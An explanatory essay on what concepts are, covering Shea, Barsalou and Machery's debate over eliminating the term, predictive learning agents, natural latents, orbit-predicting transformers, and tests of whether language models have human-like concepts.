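Suppose a rat has walked from its nest to a log and, on another day, from the log to a stream. It has also walked from the nest to the stream past a rock and a hollow. While the rat is resting, its place cells can become active without their usual sensory input. Activity that starts at the cell for the nest reaches the cell for the stream after two links by way of the log, or three by way of the rock and the hollow. If the links cover similar distances, the rat can choose the route past the log, although it has never walked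 the whole route in one journey. The cells then start responding to the senses again and guide the rat as it walks.

Shea calls a representation that works like this a "plug and play" device. The rat's brain disconnects it from the world, tries out possibilities with it, and reconnects it. The information that the log route is shorter is in the links between the cells, not in any one cell, so the rat has to run the map to get it.

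People seem to use similar maps for things other than places. In one experiment, volunteers learned about imaginary birds whose necks and legs varied in length, and their brains represented the two lengths similarly to positions in space. But each map can represent only certain relations. For example, a map of places can show which shop is nearer but not which has the higher rent.

Concepts don't seem to have this restriction. Someone can think of a violent, introverted pianist who is five feet tall, although temperament, music and height have little to do with one another. To explain this, Shea proposes that a concept connects temporary labels in working memory to the specialised systems, with their images, maps, habits of movement and emotional responses. Working memory keeps a few items in mind while a person uses them. Its labels are reusable and combine in the same way whatever they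 stand for.

Research on how people learn categories gives this proposal some support. People are worse at learning a rule about one or two features, such as that members have long necks and no spots, when they do a second task at the same time, but they can learn it without feedback. When a category depends on many features at once, a second task hardly affects learning, but people need feedback soon after each answer. They also do worse if the experimenters merely move the response key. Shea suggests that people use the labels to learn rules and the specialised systems to learn categories that depend on many features.

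The effect of moving the key suggests that some of what people learn about the more complicated category is a response tied to the key's position. A concept, such as that of a plum, doesn't depend on where a key is. The experiments are good evidence for two ways of learning, but they don't show that a single item connects the two.

### Steps that depend on form and steps that depend on content

The two ends of a concept support different kinds of steps in thinking. Some steps depend only on the form of a thought, so they would work equally well if other concepts replaced the original ones. Other steps, which Shea calls "content-specific", depend on what the particular concepts are about.

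| What the step depends on | Example | The same step with other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Every crab has claws and Bruno is a crab, so Bruno has claws | Every plum has a stone and this is a plum, so this has a stone |
| Content | The crab is skiing, so it is going downhill | The crab is sleeping, so it is going downhill |

Specialised pattern-recognition systems supply steps that are specific to particular kinds of content. The visual system, for example, goes from an arrangement of edges and contrasts to a shape without using any premise about how light falls on objects. This step usually works because edges arranged that way usually belong to that kind of shape. The visual system has learned or inherited this regularity and applies it by making the step.

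A logician could make the step about skiing formal by adding the premise that whatever skis goes downhill. But to work out the whole scene this way, a thinker would need similar premises about snow, cloth, claws and much else, and would have to find the relevant ones among everything she believes. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. A specialised system largely avoids it because its assumptions are built in, so it doesn't have to search for them.

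Those assumptions can be wrong, because people also ski across flat ground. Someone who remembers that this crab lives on a frozen lake can reason that everything on the lake is on level ground, so the crab isn't going downhill. That inference would work for anything on any lake, and it lets her correct the picture she formed from her experience of skiing. According to Shea, human thought is powerful largely because people can use each kind of step to make up for the limits of the other.

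Specialised systems don't make all the content-specific steps, because some steps between conceptual thoughts also depend on content. For example, people go straight from "that is a wasp" to "it might sting", which depends on what wasps are like. Some logical steps are also automatic, so whether a step depends on content is a separate question from how fast it is or whether the person is aware of making it.

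Simulations can also take many considerations into account at once. Fodor thought it was a mystery how people choose the best explanation, because almost any kind of evidence could be relevant and step-by-step reasoning would take too long to check it all. Shea answers with the example of a party guest deciding how to cross a crowded room. In a single imagined scene, the guest can allow for the furniture, her own size, and how the people she passes feel about one another. Shea admits that showing how a system could do this doesn't show how people actually choose the best explanation.

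### Making the scene match the thought

A simulation also has to reflect the order of the concepts that produced it. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same concepts, but people imagine different things. Shea thinks existing models solve only half of this problem. With a method like Smolensky's, the system can recover the same item for the dog from either thought. That explains how both thoughts can be about dogs, but not why someone pictures an attacking dog for the first and an injured dog for the second.

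He tentatively proposes treating a person's information about dogs as a region in a space with many dimensions, such as size and colour. The thought of a big dog uses only the part of the region where size is high. He suggests there may also be a dimension for whether a dog is acting or being acted on. When the label for "dog" is in the position of the biter, it calls up only the part of the region that fits a dog acting. The information about the man and about biting then adjusts to fit.

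This would distinguish an attacking dog from an injured one. It works less well for the thought that the dog is biting the man while the man is biting the cat. The man is both biting and being bitten, and his place on that dimension doesn't show which animal he is biting. The labels are still needed to record who bites whom, so the specialised systems can't replace them.

The labels also have to express negation, because the same scene can accompany both a thought and its denial, as the image of a pear can.

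### Whether the concept is the simulation

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou claims that a concept is a simulation of perceptual states. According to Machery, defenders of this kind of view hold that the information in a concept has the same format as perceptions and movements, and that thinking with the concept consists mostly in re-enacting them. Thinking about a plum would mean recreating some of what happens when one sees, holds or eats one. On this view, specialised machinery would perform all the functions that Shea divides between two ends.

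A good deal of evidence suggests that the senses play some part in thinking. In 2003, Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou asked people to decide quickly whether things have certain properties. Participants confirmed that a blender can be loud slightly faster after a question about another sound, such as leaves rustling, than after one about a taste. This is what one would expect if they used hearing to answer both sound questions but had to switch from taste to hearing after the taste question.

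Brain scans provide similar evidence. In one study that Machery describes, people learned to use new tools and later matched pictures of them. They needed to know only the tools' shapes to do this, but brain areas that store information about how tools move also became active. Many other studies have found that understanding words activates areas in or near those used for perception and movement.

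However, activity in a sensory area doesn't show that the concept is located there. When someone thinks about a plum, her brain might first activate a representation that isn't tied to any particular sense, and the activity might then spread to areas for taste and touch. According to Machery, this explanation fits the scans as well as the one that locates concepts in sensory areas. He adds that the activity is often just in front of the perceptual areas, which suggests that it might belong to separate representations.

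He also objects that both sides accept that thinking sometimes uses images. Most people count the windows in their house by picturing it. Experiments would support Barsalou's claim only if they showed that people use nothing else, even when they think about things that are hard to picture. But most of the experiments are about things that are easy to picture, and people seem to represent the number of objects in a group, or of sounds in a sequence, without using any one sense. The evidence would be stronger if damage to a sensory area, or temporarily disrupting it, reliably prevented people from thinking about the things they normally perceive with it, as well as from imagining them.

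Shea accepts that the evidence shows perception, movement and emotion strongly influence thought. His own account predicts this, because using a concept gives access to all three. But he doesn't conclude that the concept is the simulation. Some of the specialised information, such as a map of places, doesn't belong to a single sense. Perceptions also combine in too limited a way. The visual system can attach a colour to an object someone is watching, but it probably can't attach a personality, while people can easily think that the object is kind. So it is better to treat the simulation as something people do with a concept than as the concept itself.

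### Whether anything stays the same between occasions

Barsalou has also questioned whether people keep stable concepts. He found that people rate different birds as typical when he asked them to take the point of view of someone in China. Different people's ratings also agree only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5. He concluded that people construct a new concept in working memory each time, to suit what they are doing.

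Machery thinks this goes too far. Someone who answers as she thinks a person in China would isn't using her own concept, and disagreement between people doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent. When the same people rate the same things twice, their two sets of ratings correlate at about 0.8.

Some of Barsalou's own results also suggest that certain information comes to mind whatever the context. In 1982 he found that people confirmed that skunks stink about as quickly after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that stank up the neighbourhood. But they were slower to confirm that one can walk on a roof after reading about a roof's renovation than after reading about a roof that creaked under a repairman. People seem to think of a skunk's smell by default, but of walking on a roof only when the context makes it relevant.

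### The case for dropping "concept"

The information that comes to mind by default is what Machery means by a concept. He thinks that people typically have several such bodies of information about the same thing, and his argument for dropping the word relies on their being very different from one another:

1. A natural kind is a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common cause. Samples of water, for example, behave alike because they consist of the same molecules.
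2. Prototypes, exemplars and theories contain different kinds of information and often work through different processes. People probably also learn them in different ways.
3. Concepts include all three, so they are not a natural kind.
4. Psychologists should drop a term that doesn't pick out a natural kind unless its benefits clearly outweigh its costs.

The three do have some things in common, such as being information in long-term memory that people use in reasoning. Machery answers that psychologists used these similarities to decide what to call a concept, so they didn't discover them. He thinks the word "concept" does harm because it encourages psychologists to look for a single theory of things that need several. They have spent decades, for example, trying to show that concepts are prototypes or that they are exemplars.

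Part of his evidence is that different people seem to use different kinds of information for the same task. Most people use similarity or typicality to judge whether a property of one kind of thing will extend to another. When landscapers and other tree experts were asked to make such judgements about trees, they often reasoned about causes instead.

Machery also reports that between 20% and 80% of people, depending on the example, agreed with both sentences in an apparently contradictory pair, such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit." He suggests that people used a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other. If people don't use either one to correct the other, he says, the theory and the prototype are two concepts of tomatoes, not two parts of one.

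But "in a sense" prompts people to look for a meaning that would make each sentence true, and Machery accepts that other explanations are possible. Löhr (2023) points out in *Are concepts a natural kind?* that people can often resolve the contradiction by thinking about it, for example by deciding that tomatoes are fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. Löhr takes this as a sign that the two pieces of information were already connected, unlike most people's beliefs about gold and water. People's ability to resolve the contradiction on reflection also fits Shea's suggestion that they notice contradictions mainly between thoughts they hold in mind together.

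Another problem is that theories may not come to mind by default. In a commentary on Machery, the philosopher Thomas Blanchard points out that Lance Rips didn't ask people to hurry in his experiment with the pizza and the quarter. When other psychologists repeated the experiment and asked for quick answers, they didn't get the same result. People may therefore use theories only when they have time to look for more information. If so, those theories wouldn't be concepts by Machery's definition, and he would have to remove one of the three kinds on his list. In a later experiment, people did use causal knowledge under time pressure, but they may only have been giving more weight to certain features when they judged similarity.

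### Replies that keep the concept

In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, Weiskopf agrees that prototypes, exemplars and theories are different, but argues that psychology would explain less without the notion of a concept. He thinks concepts are a functional kind, meaning they belong together because of what they do in the mind. Creatures that have them can think about things they aren't perceiving, bring together information from unrelated subjects, and combine what they know in new ways. He says that models with nothing that plays this role, such as B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, have failed to explain human thought.

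The failure of behaviourism is weaker evidence than Weiskopf suggests. Behaviourists tried to do without any inner representations, so their failure doesn't show which ones psychologists need. His example from vision is more convincing. The visual system may have prototypes too, such as an average face, and people can't freely combine these with other ideas. With only the word "prototype", psychologists couldn't distinguish a visual prototype from one that someone can use to plan a dinner. Machery says they could talk about "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition" instead. Weiskopf would reply that the obvious way to define higher cognition is as cognition that involves concepts.

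The philosopher David Danks, in another commentary on Machery, tries to show that the three kinds are special cases of one. He has proved that each of the standard theories corresponds to a class of graphical models, the networks of linked variables that also appear in predictive processing. For any given prototype or set of exemplars, there is a graphical model that would sort things in exactly the same way. This weakens the argument that no single theory could fit all the behaviour. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the proof doesn't show that the brain uses one mechanism for all three kinds. Michel tries to supply such a mechanism by treating concepts as units in a predictive model.

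Other philosophers accept that the mechanisms differ but say that they all implement one coarser kind. For example, pendulums, quartz crystals and falling sand all keep time. Someone who repairs pendulums gains little from thinking about clocks in general, but a railway manager needs the general category because she has to know that the stations' clocks agree, however they work. *Keeping concepts in context* similarly suggests judging a scientific classification by its value for a particular field's purposes, and doubts that scientists use only terms for natural kinds.

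This reply succeeds only if there is something to discover about concepts in general beyond their definition. Machery's review of the evidence offers a possible example. He concludes that people use different processes to categorise with prototypes, exemplars and theories, and probably to generalise with them too. But when people combine concepts, he says, a single process seems to draw on all three. If he is right, prototypes, exemplars and theories have this process in common, and psychologists had to discover that by experiment.

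### A token or a body of information

How strong Machery's argument is depends largely on whether a concept is a body of information or the token that gives access to it. If it is a body of information, he is right that there are very different kinds of concept, and his opponents have to find something important that these kinds share. Löhr and Weiskopf may have found it, in the way the information connects or in what people can do with it. But someone who studies how people remember examples might reasonably prefer to speak of exemplars rather than concepts.

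If a concept is a token, then prototypes, exemplars and theories are kinds of information that a token can call up, not kinds of concept. This matches Shea's distinction between a concept and a conception. Differences in the information don't show that the tokens differ, just as a library may use one sort of catalogue card for maps, novels and recordings. So even if Machery is right about everything he says psychologists have discovered, on the token definition those findings give no reason to think that concepts aren't a single kind.

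The result about tomatoes also means something different. A person might have one token for tomatoes and use it to retrieve inconsistent information, or she might have two tokens without realising that they stand for the same thing. To find out which, an experimenter could tell her during a conversation about botany that a disease affects this year's tomatoes, then see whether she hesitates to put them in a salad. If she does, a fact she learned about a fruit has affected what she thinks about a vegetable. That would suggest a single token but wouldn't prove there is only one, because she could have two tokens and believe that they stand for the same thing.

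The token definition preserves the notion of a concept only if people have such tokens. Shea describes the idea of labels in the prefrontal cortex as a popular account, and its details are uncertain. He also leaves open whether the labels depend on language. If they are words that people say silently to themselves, Harnad's proposal to speak only of category detectors and names would describe human thought quite well. Creatures without language could then have prototypes, exemplars and even simple theories without having concepts in this sense.

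## Artificial agents that learn to predict their observations

An agent that learns only by prediction has a stream of observations and the errors in its predictions. Nobody tells it which objects exist or which categories matter, so any concepts it has must come from its designers or from reducing those errors.

An agent that predicts accurately has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different observations. For example, if a light repeats the pattern on, on, off, the agent must be in different internal states after the first "on" and after the second, because the two look alike but different readings follow them. The agent doesn't have to distinguish histories that always lead to the same observations, and its internal states can take any form that produces the right predictions. A counter that cycles through three positions can predict the light perfectly, but few people would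 say that it has concepts.

### Inventing an item for a hidden condition

In *Made-Up Minds* (1991), the computer scientist Gary Drescher described a program that learns to predict the results of its own actions. He based it on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how infants learn that objects continue to exist when out of sight. The program controls a simulated body with a hand and an eye. It stores its knowledge as schemas, each of which predicts that a particular result will follow if the program takes a particular action in a particular context. Contexts and results are made of items that can be on or off, and at first these items only register sensations, such as a touch on the hand.

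The program begins by looking for results that an action makes more likely. In an invented example, the agent feels something after 5% of its reaches forward but after only 0.5% of its other actions. Most reaches fail, but touch is ten times as likely after a reach, so the program creates a schema linking reaching to touch. It then compares successful reaches with failed ones. If 90% of reaches succeed when the agent sees an object straight ahead, the program adds that item to the schema's context.

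This method finds only conditions that the agent can already sense. When the agent is looking elsewhere, some reaches still succeed, and none of its items distinguishes them from the ones that fail. But the successes come in runs, because an object that was there a moment ago is probably still there. When the program finds runs like this, it invents a new item, which Drescher calls a synthetic item. An agent could come to represent a plum it no longer sees in the following way:

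1. The program creates an item that stands for whatever makes the reach forward succeed.
2. A successful reach turns the item on, and a failed one turns it off.
3. The program learns that reaches also tend to succeed after the agent has seen something straight ahead, so seeing a plum there now turns the item on too.
4. The agent looks away. The visual items turn off, but the new item stays on for about as long as the condition has usually lasted.
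5. The agent predicts that it will touch something if it reaches forward, and can use this prediction in a plan.

The new item isn't a combination of the agent's original sensations, because it can be on or off regardless of what the agent is sensing. This helps answer the argument that a learner can't acquire a category it doesn't already represent. The item also has some stimulus independence, and it can be wrong. If someone takes the plum while the agent is looking away, the item stays on even though reaching for the plum would fail.

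It does much less to meet the generality constraint. The agent learns about objects on its left through a different reach, which produces a different item, and the two items have no part in common. They are more like a vervet's separate alarm calls than like the sentences "the plum is ahead" and "the plum is on the left". Drescher's simulation progressed to items for touchable objects at particular places, but he could only sketch how the program might go on to represent an object independently of its location. The method also needed a lot of computing resources, because the program kept statistics on every pairing of a schema with an item, and 1,000 of each make a million pairs.

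In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh showed mathematically that a system can represent a hidden state entirely by predicting what it would observe if it took certain actions. This makes hidden states easier to define, but it doesn't divide them into objects and properties.

### Explaining a sequence with objects and rules

In *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), Richard Evans, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that successful prediction is only a sign that a system has made sense of its observations. Their program, the Apperception Engine, has to explain a sequence of sensor readings with a theory made up of objects, predicates and rules. It tries increasingly large vocabularies, adding properties or objects that the sensors don't report.

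The theory also has to be unified in four ways. A chain of relations must connect every object to every other. Each predicate must belong to a group of alternatives, as "on" and "off" do. The facts at any one time must be consistent, and general rules must connect each moment to the next.

One small example has two sensors and ten time steps, with six of the twenty readings missing.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
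|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A, reading | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor A, theory | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| Sensor B, reading | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
| Sensor B, theory | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |

The theory adds three hidden properties, called stages 1, 2 and 3 here. Each sensor cycles through the stages in order, and is on in stages 1 and 2 and off in stage 3. Sensor A starts in stage 2 and sensor B in stage 1. These few statements match all fourteen readings and fill in the other six, including those at the beginning and the end.

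The engine's rules can't mention particular objects, so the same rules cover both sensors and would cover a third. Either sensor can be in any stage. The theory therefore meets Gareth Evans's generality constraint within its tiny vocabulary, while Drescher's items don't meet the constraint. The theory also contains a relation between the two sensors that none of its rules uses, only because the engine requires a chain of relations between objects.

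This requirement seems more useful in harder tasks. Evans and colleagues tested the engine on five kinds of problem, including nursery tunes and objects that pass out of view, and its performance fell noticeably when they removed any of the four conditions. They report that the full engine did much better than neural networks and matched human performance on sequence puzzles from intelligence tests. However, each problem contained less than 300 bits of data, so we can infer little from the comparison about networks that train on billions of examples.

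The engine also needed readings that someone had already divided into categories such as "on" and "off". In *Making sense of raw input* (2021), Richard Evans and others added a small neural network that learns to categorise raw data while the engine learns the rules. Scaling was another difficulty. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports that the engine can write much larger programs than comparable systems, but suggests using newer search techniques for harder problems.

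The engine is good evidence that objects, predicates and general rules help a system predict from very little data. But its designers supplied the variables and the form of the rules, much as rebinding was built into the template-rebinding model, so it is not evidence that an agent would develop these things by learning to predict.

### When two agents should find the same variable

If agents do invent hidden variables, different agents might invent different ones. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to specify which variables agents should share. They call these "natural latents". In statistics, a latent variable is one that nobody observes directly.

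Suppose that half the coins in a bag land heads 70% of the time and the other half land heads 30% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 200 times. Let Λ be the type of coin, *X*₁ the first hundred flips and *X*₂ the second hundred. For Λ to be a natural latent, it must first make the two batches independent of each other:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

For someone who doesn't know which type of coin it is, the flips are not independent. She first gives heads a probability of 50%. If the first flip is heads, the coin is 70% likely to be the type that favours heads, so the probability of another head rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Someone who knows that the coin favours heads will say 70% whatever the earlier flips were.

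The other condition is that Λ can be recovered from each batch alone:

H(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0

Here H(Λ | *X*₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*₁. Before any flips the uncertainty is one bit. A single flip reduces it only to 0.88, so the type of coin wouldn't be a natural latent if each part of the data were one flip. A hundred flips reduce it almost to zero, because fewer than one batch in 40,000 from a coin that favours heads lacks a majority of heads.

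Other variables meet only one of the conditions:

| Variable | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The type of coin | Yes | Yes, almost always |
| The type of coin and the result of the first flip | Yes | No, because the second batch doesn't reveal the first flip |
| The fact that it is a coin | No | Yes |

Requiring independence excludes variables that leave out something the batches share. Requiring recoverability excludes variables with extra detail from one batch.

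John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, gives the example of a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. After a short time, even an extremely intelligent observer can predict the gas's motion only from its total energy, volume and number of molecules. Observers can also work out roughly the same energy from different small regions of the gas. These facts don't depend on the observer, so Wentworth expects any mind that predicts gases well to use the same few quantities.

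The coin shows why two agents' variables should match. Suppose one agent's variable, A, makes the batches independent, and another agent's variable, B, can be recovered exactly from either batch:

1. Once someone knows A, the first batch tells her nothing more about the second.
2. If she were still unsure of B, the first batch would reveal it. She would then know something new about the second batch, because B can be recovered from that batch too.
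3. This contradicts step 1, so knowing A must already be enough to know B.

If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the agents differ at most in how they label the same information. Wentworth and Lorell hope that much of the world works like this. People could then look inside an AI system, find concepts they share with it, and use one of them to specify what the system should aim for.

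The argument requires the agents to agree about the probabilities of what they observe and to divide their observations into the same parts. It also doesn't guarantee that a suitable variable exists. Ripeness meets the conditions only roughly, because the colour of a dyed plum doesn't reveal whether it is ripe. The result can still hold approximately when the conditions are approximately met, but the further they are from being met, the more the agents' variables can differ.

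A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that "love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds work, so an AI system might have no use for them. This is a strong objection to the practical hope, since people care a lot about such concepts. An AI system that predicts human behaviour would have some reason to represent them, but it could represent what people find funny without finding anything funny itself. The same commenter thinks the theory generalises too quickly from a few examples and treats a particular tree and the category of trees as the same sort of thing. Thinking that this tree is an oak requires distinguishing the particular tree from the category.

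According to another comment on the post, neural networks improve by small steps, so they are very unlikely to find a mechanism that has a thousand parts and is useless until all of them are in place. Two networks could therefore miss the best variable, or learn different substitutes for it. The convergence argument applies only to agents that have already found variables meeting the conditions.

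### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Wentworth says that natural latents may identify the variables that belong in a scientific law, but reveal little about how those variables are related. Planetary motion is a good place to test whether a predictive system finds either, because physicists know the answer. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

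*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the planet's last position.

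The researchers then fine-tuned the network on a new task, training it further on a small number of examples to estimate the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They used our own solar system and supplied 1% of the true forces. The network's estimates for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 9,000 solar systems. They then used a program that searches for simple formulas to find the one that best described the network's answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its answers every time, so the task was possible.

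The network also did badly in a more general test. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer depended in some simple way on the planet's true position, velocity and mass. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. The researchers conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of a single law.

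They also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and ten of the true forces, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model could have known Newton's law without realising that it applied.

### Two replies

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, initially random. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring intervals were close together, and did so only roughly. Without an accurate map of space, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

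Liu and colleagues trained new networks directly on the coordinates, adding noise to make them more robust. They also varied how many past positions each network could use. This matters because a network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, while one that sees only the last two has to estimate the sun's pull, or something equivalent. For example, if a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line in one time step, it would reach 14 next without any force. If it reaches only 13.5, the sun's pull accounts for the difference.

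The researchers checked how much of the variation in each quantity they could recover from a simple weighted sum of a network's internal activity:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The networks given more past positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, training for the most accurate predictions favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of how the world works.

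Their result may not carry over to the original task. In their simulations the sun always had the same mass, so a planet's position was enough to determine the pull on it. Vafa and colleagues had varied the sun's mass, which a network can't infer from two positions. It would need at least a third to measure how strongly the planet's path was bending.

The other reply is that fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, but first looked for the force in a network without changing its weights. In unfamiliar solar systems, a weighted sum of the network's activity correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. All the suns in their fine-tuning examples had the same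 mass, and the network lost information about speed and distance during fine-tuning.

This is a good reason to distrust tests that rely only on fine-tuning, but it explains the poor force predictions for our solar system better than the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues used suns of many different masses for the larger test. A correlation of 0.91 also leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the undamaged network contained 1/*r*², but added it to another term, whereas Newton's law multiplies it by the two masses.

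A more basic problem is that researchers can sometimes recover a quantity from a network that doesn't use it. To find out whether this network uses force, they could change the part of its activity that seems to represent force and see whether the predicted orbit bends by the right amount. If it did, and the same change affected the network's answers in other tasks, that would be much better evidence of a single representation of force.

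### What accurate prediction shows

The orbit network can't simply have memorised its training data, since it predicted solar systems it had never seen. A planet's next position depends on its speed and direction as well as its current position. The network must therefore have kept track of something that carries this information, even though it learned only from positions.

The network's failure with forces doesn't show that it had no concepts. Kepler had concepts of planets and ellipses without having Newton's concept of force. The stronger evidence against the network is that its answers followed a different formula in each sample. A person who has a concept of force can use it to think about planets, tides and falling plums. If the network had a representation of force it could use across tasks, fine-tuning should have been able to use it, unless Internò and colleagues are right that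 fine-tuning destroyed it.

Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation for such failures in Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces on a grid. They trained networks to predict the next move from the previous ones, and the networks almost always chose legal moves. When they then fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but its mistaken board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Two boards with the same legal moves can still lead to different games later, so a perfect predictor would eventually need to distinguish them. But a network that learns mainly from its next-move errors gets less training in telling them apart.

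Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. In one, a transformer had to judge which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer trained from scratch was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for one that had first learned to predict moves. The pretrained transformer had evidently learned something about the board that was useful for more than choosing a legal move, even if it hadn't learned to represent every piece.

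## Whether language models have concepts

Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, in their case a token, which is a word or part of a word. Meta's Llama 3, used in several of the experiments below, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. The people who wrote that text used categories such as plum, debt and sonnet, so a model that predicts it well probably picks up many of their distinctions. To have the concepts people have, however, a model would need representations that roughly match human categories, recombine freely and stay the same from one use to the next. Researchers have tested these properties separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

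### Matching human categories

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 example descriptions, each followed by the word for the thing described. They then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and let it supply the word. It produced exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% of the time after 24.

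The model could have been matching descriptions to words it had seen beside them. To check, the researchers showed it a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked it about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples about other things, it shifted to the right word.

Xu and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity for each description and calculated how similar the activity was for every pair of things. The similarities hardly depended on which examples came first. With 24 examples, they correlated at 0.97 with the similarities the model produced after 120 examples. The researchers then used the similarities to predict human judgements:

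| Task | Result with Llama 3's representations | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sort things into human categories, such as animals and food | 90.6% correct | 77.9% with older word vectors |
| Choose the odd one out of three things | Same choice as people 52.4% of the time | 67.7% is the most that disagreement between people allows, and 33.3% is chance |
| Rate things on a feature, such as animals by speed | Median correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings | 0.95 between two halves of the human ratings |

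The model did worst on the odd-one-out task when people had chosen by colour or texture, as one would expect of a system that has only read about colour and texture. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They used an algorithm to group 1,049 items, drawn from 34 categories in 1970s psychology experiments, by their representations in more than 40 models. The groups matched human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the models' representations reflected typicality only weakly. In most text-generating models, the similarity between an item's word and the category's word correlated with people's typicality ratings at less than 0.15.

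The two studies may disagree partly because they obtained their representations differently. Those typicality figures come from comparing a model's initial vectors for single words, while Xu and colleagues had the model infer what a whole description referred to. In any case, typicality belongs to what Shea calls a conception, so a poor match doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

A good match with human categories is also weak evidence that a model has concepts. Shani and colleagues found that Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, matched human categories about as well as many recent models. Such a list can't take part in an inference or a plan. The test therefore doesn't detect whatever recent models have that Word2Vec lacks.

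### Compression and detail

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress more aggressively than people do. They score each way of grouping items by adding two numbers, and a lower total is better. One is the average number of bits needed to say which group an item is in. The other is the distortion, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. As an invented example, suppose a model's representations place four foods on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11:

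| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| 0 with 1, 10 with 11 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 with 10, 1 with 11 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Each food alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The groups derived from the models always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models group items in a statistically efficient way, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly.

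This may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The distances are between the models' own representations, and the algorithm that forms the models' groups works by making those distances small. If people grouped the foods as in the third row because two of them keep well and two don't, their grouping would look inefficient only because the model had placed the foods by some other property, such as sweetness. A fair comparison would also measure distortion in a space based on people's judgements.

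### How a model binds an attribute to an entity

Someone who reads that the plum is ripe and the pear is bruised has to remember which description goes with which fruit. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, with no separate memory for such pairings, and updates the lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. What a head copies depends on how well the two tokens' numbers match.

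In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that large models bind by adding matching markers to these lists. In the example, the model would add one marker to "plum" and "ripe" and another to "pear" and "bruised". To describe the pear, it would look up the attribute with the pear's marker.

To see how a network acquires binding, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 450,000 short programs. A program might contain the lines *a* = 3, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, mixed with irrelevant lines, and end by asking for the value of *c*. The network went through three phases:

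1. It learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
2. It learned to guess a digit from the first or second line. This was often correct because long chains tended to start there, and accuracy rose to 56%.
3. It learned to follow the chain from line to line, and was right more than 99.9% of the time on new programs.

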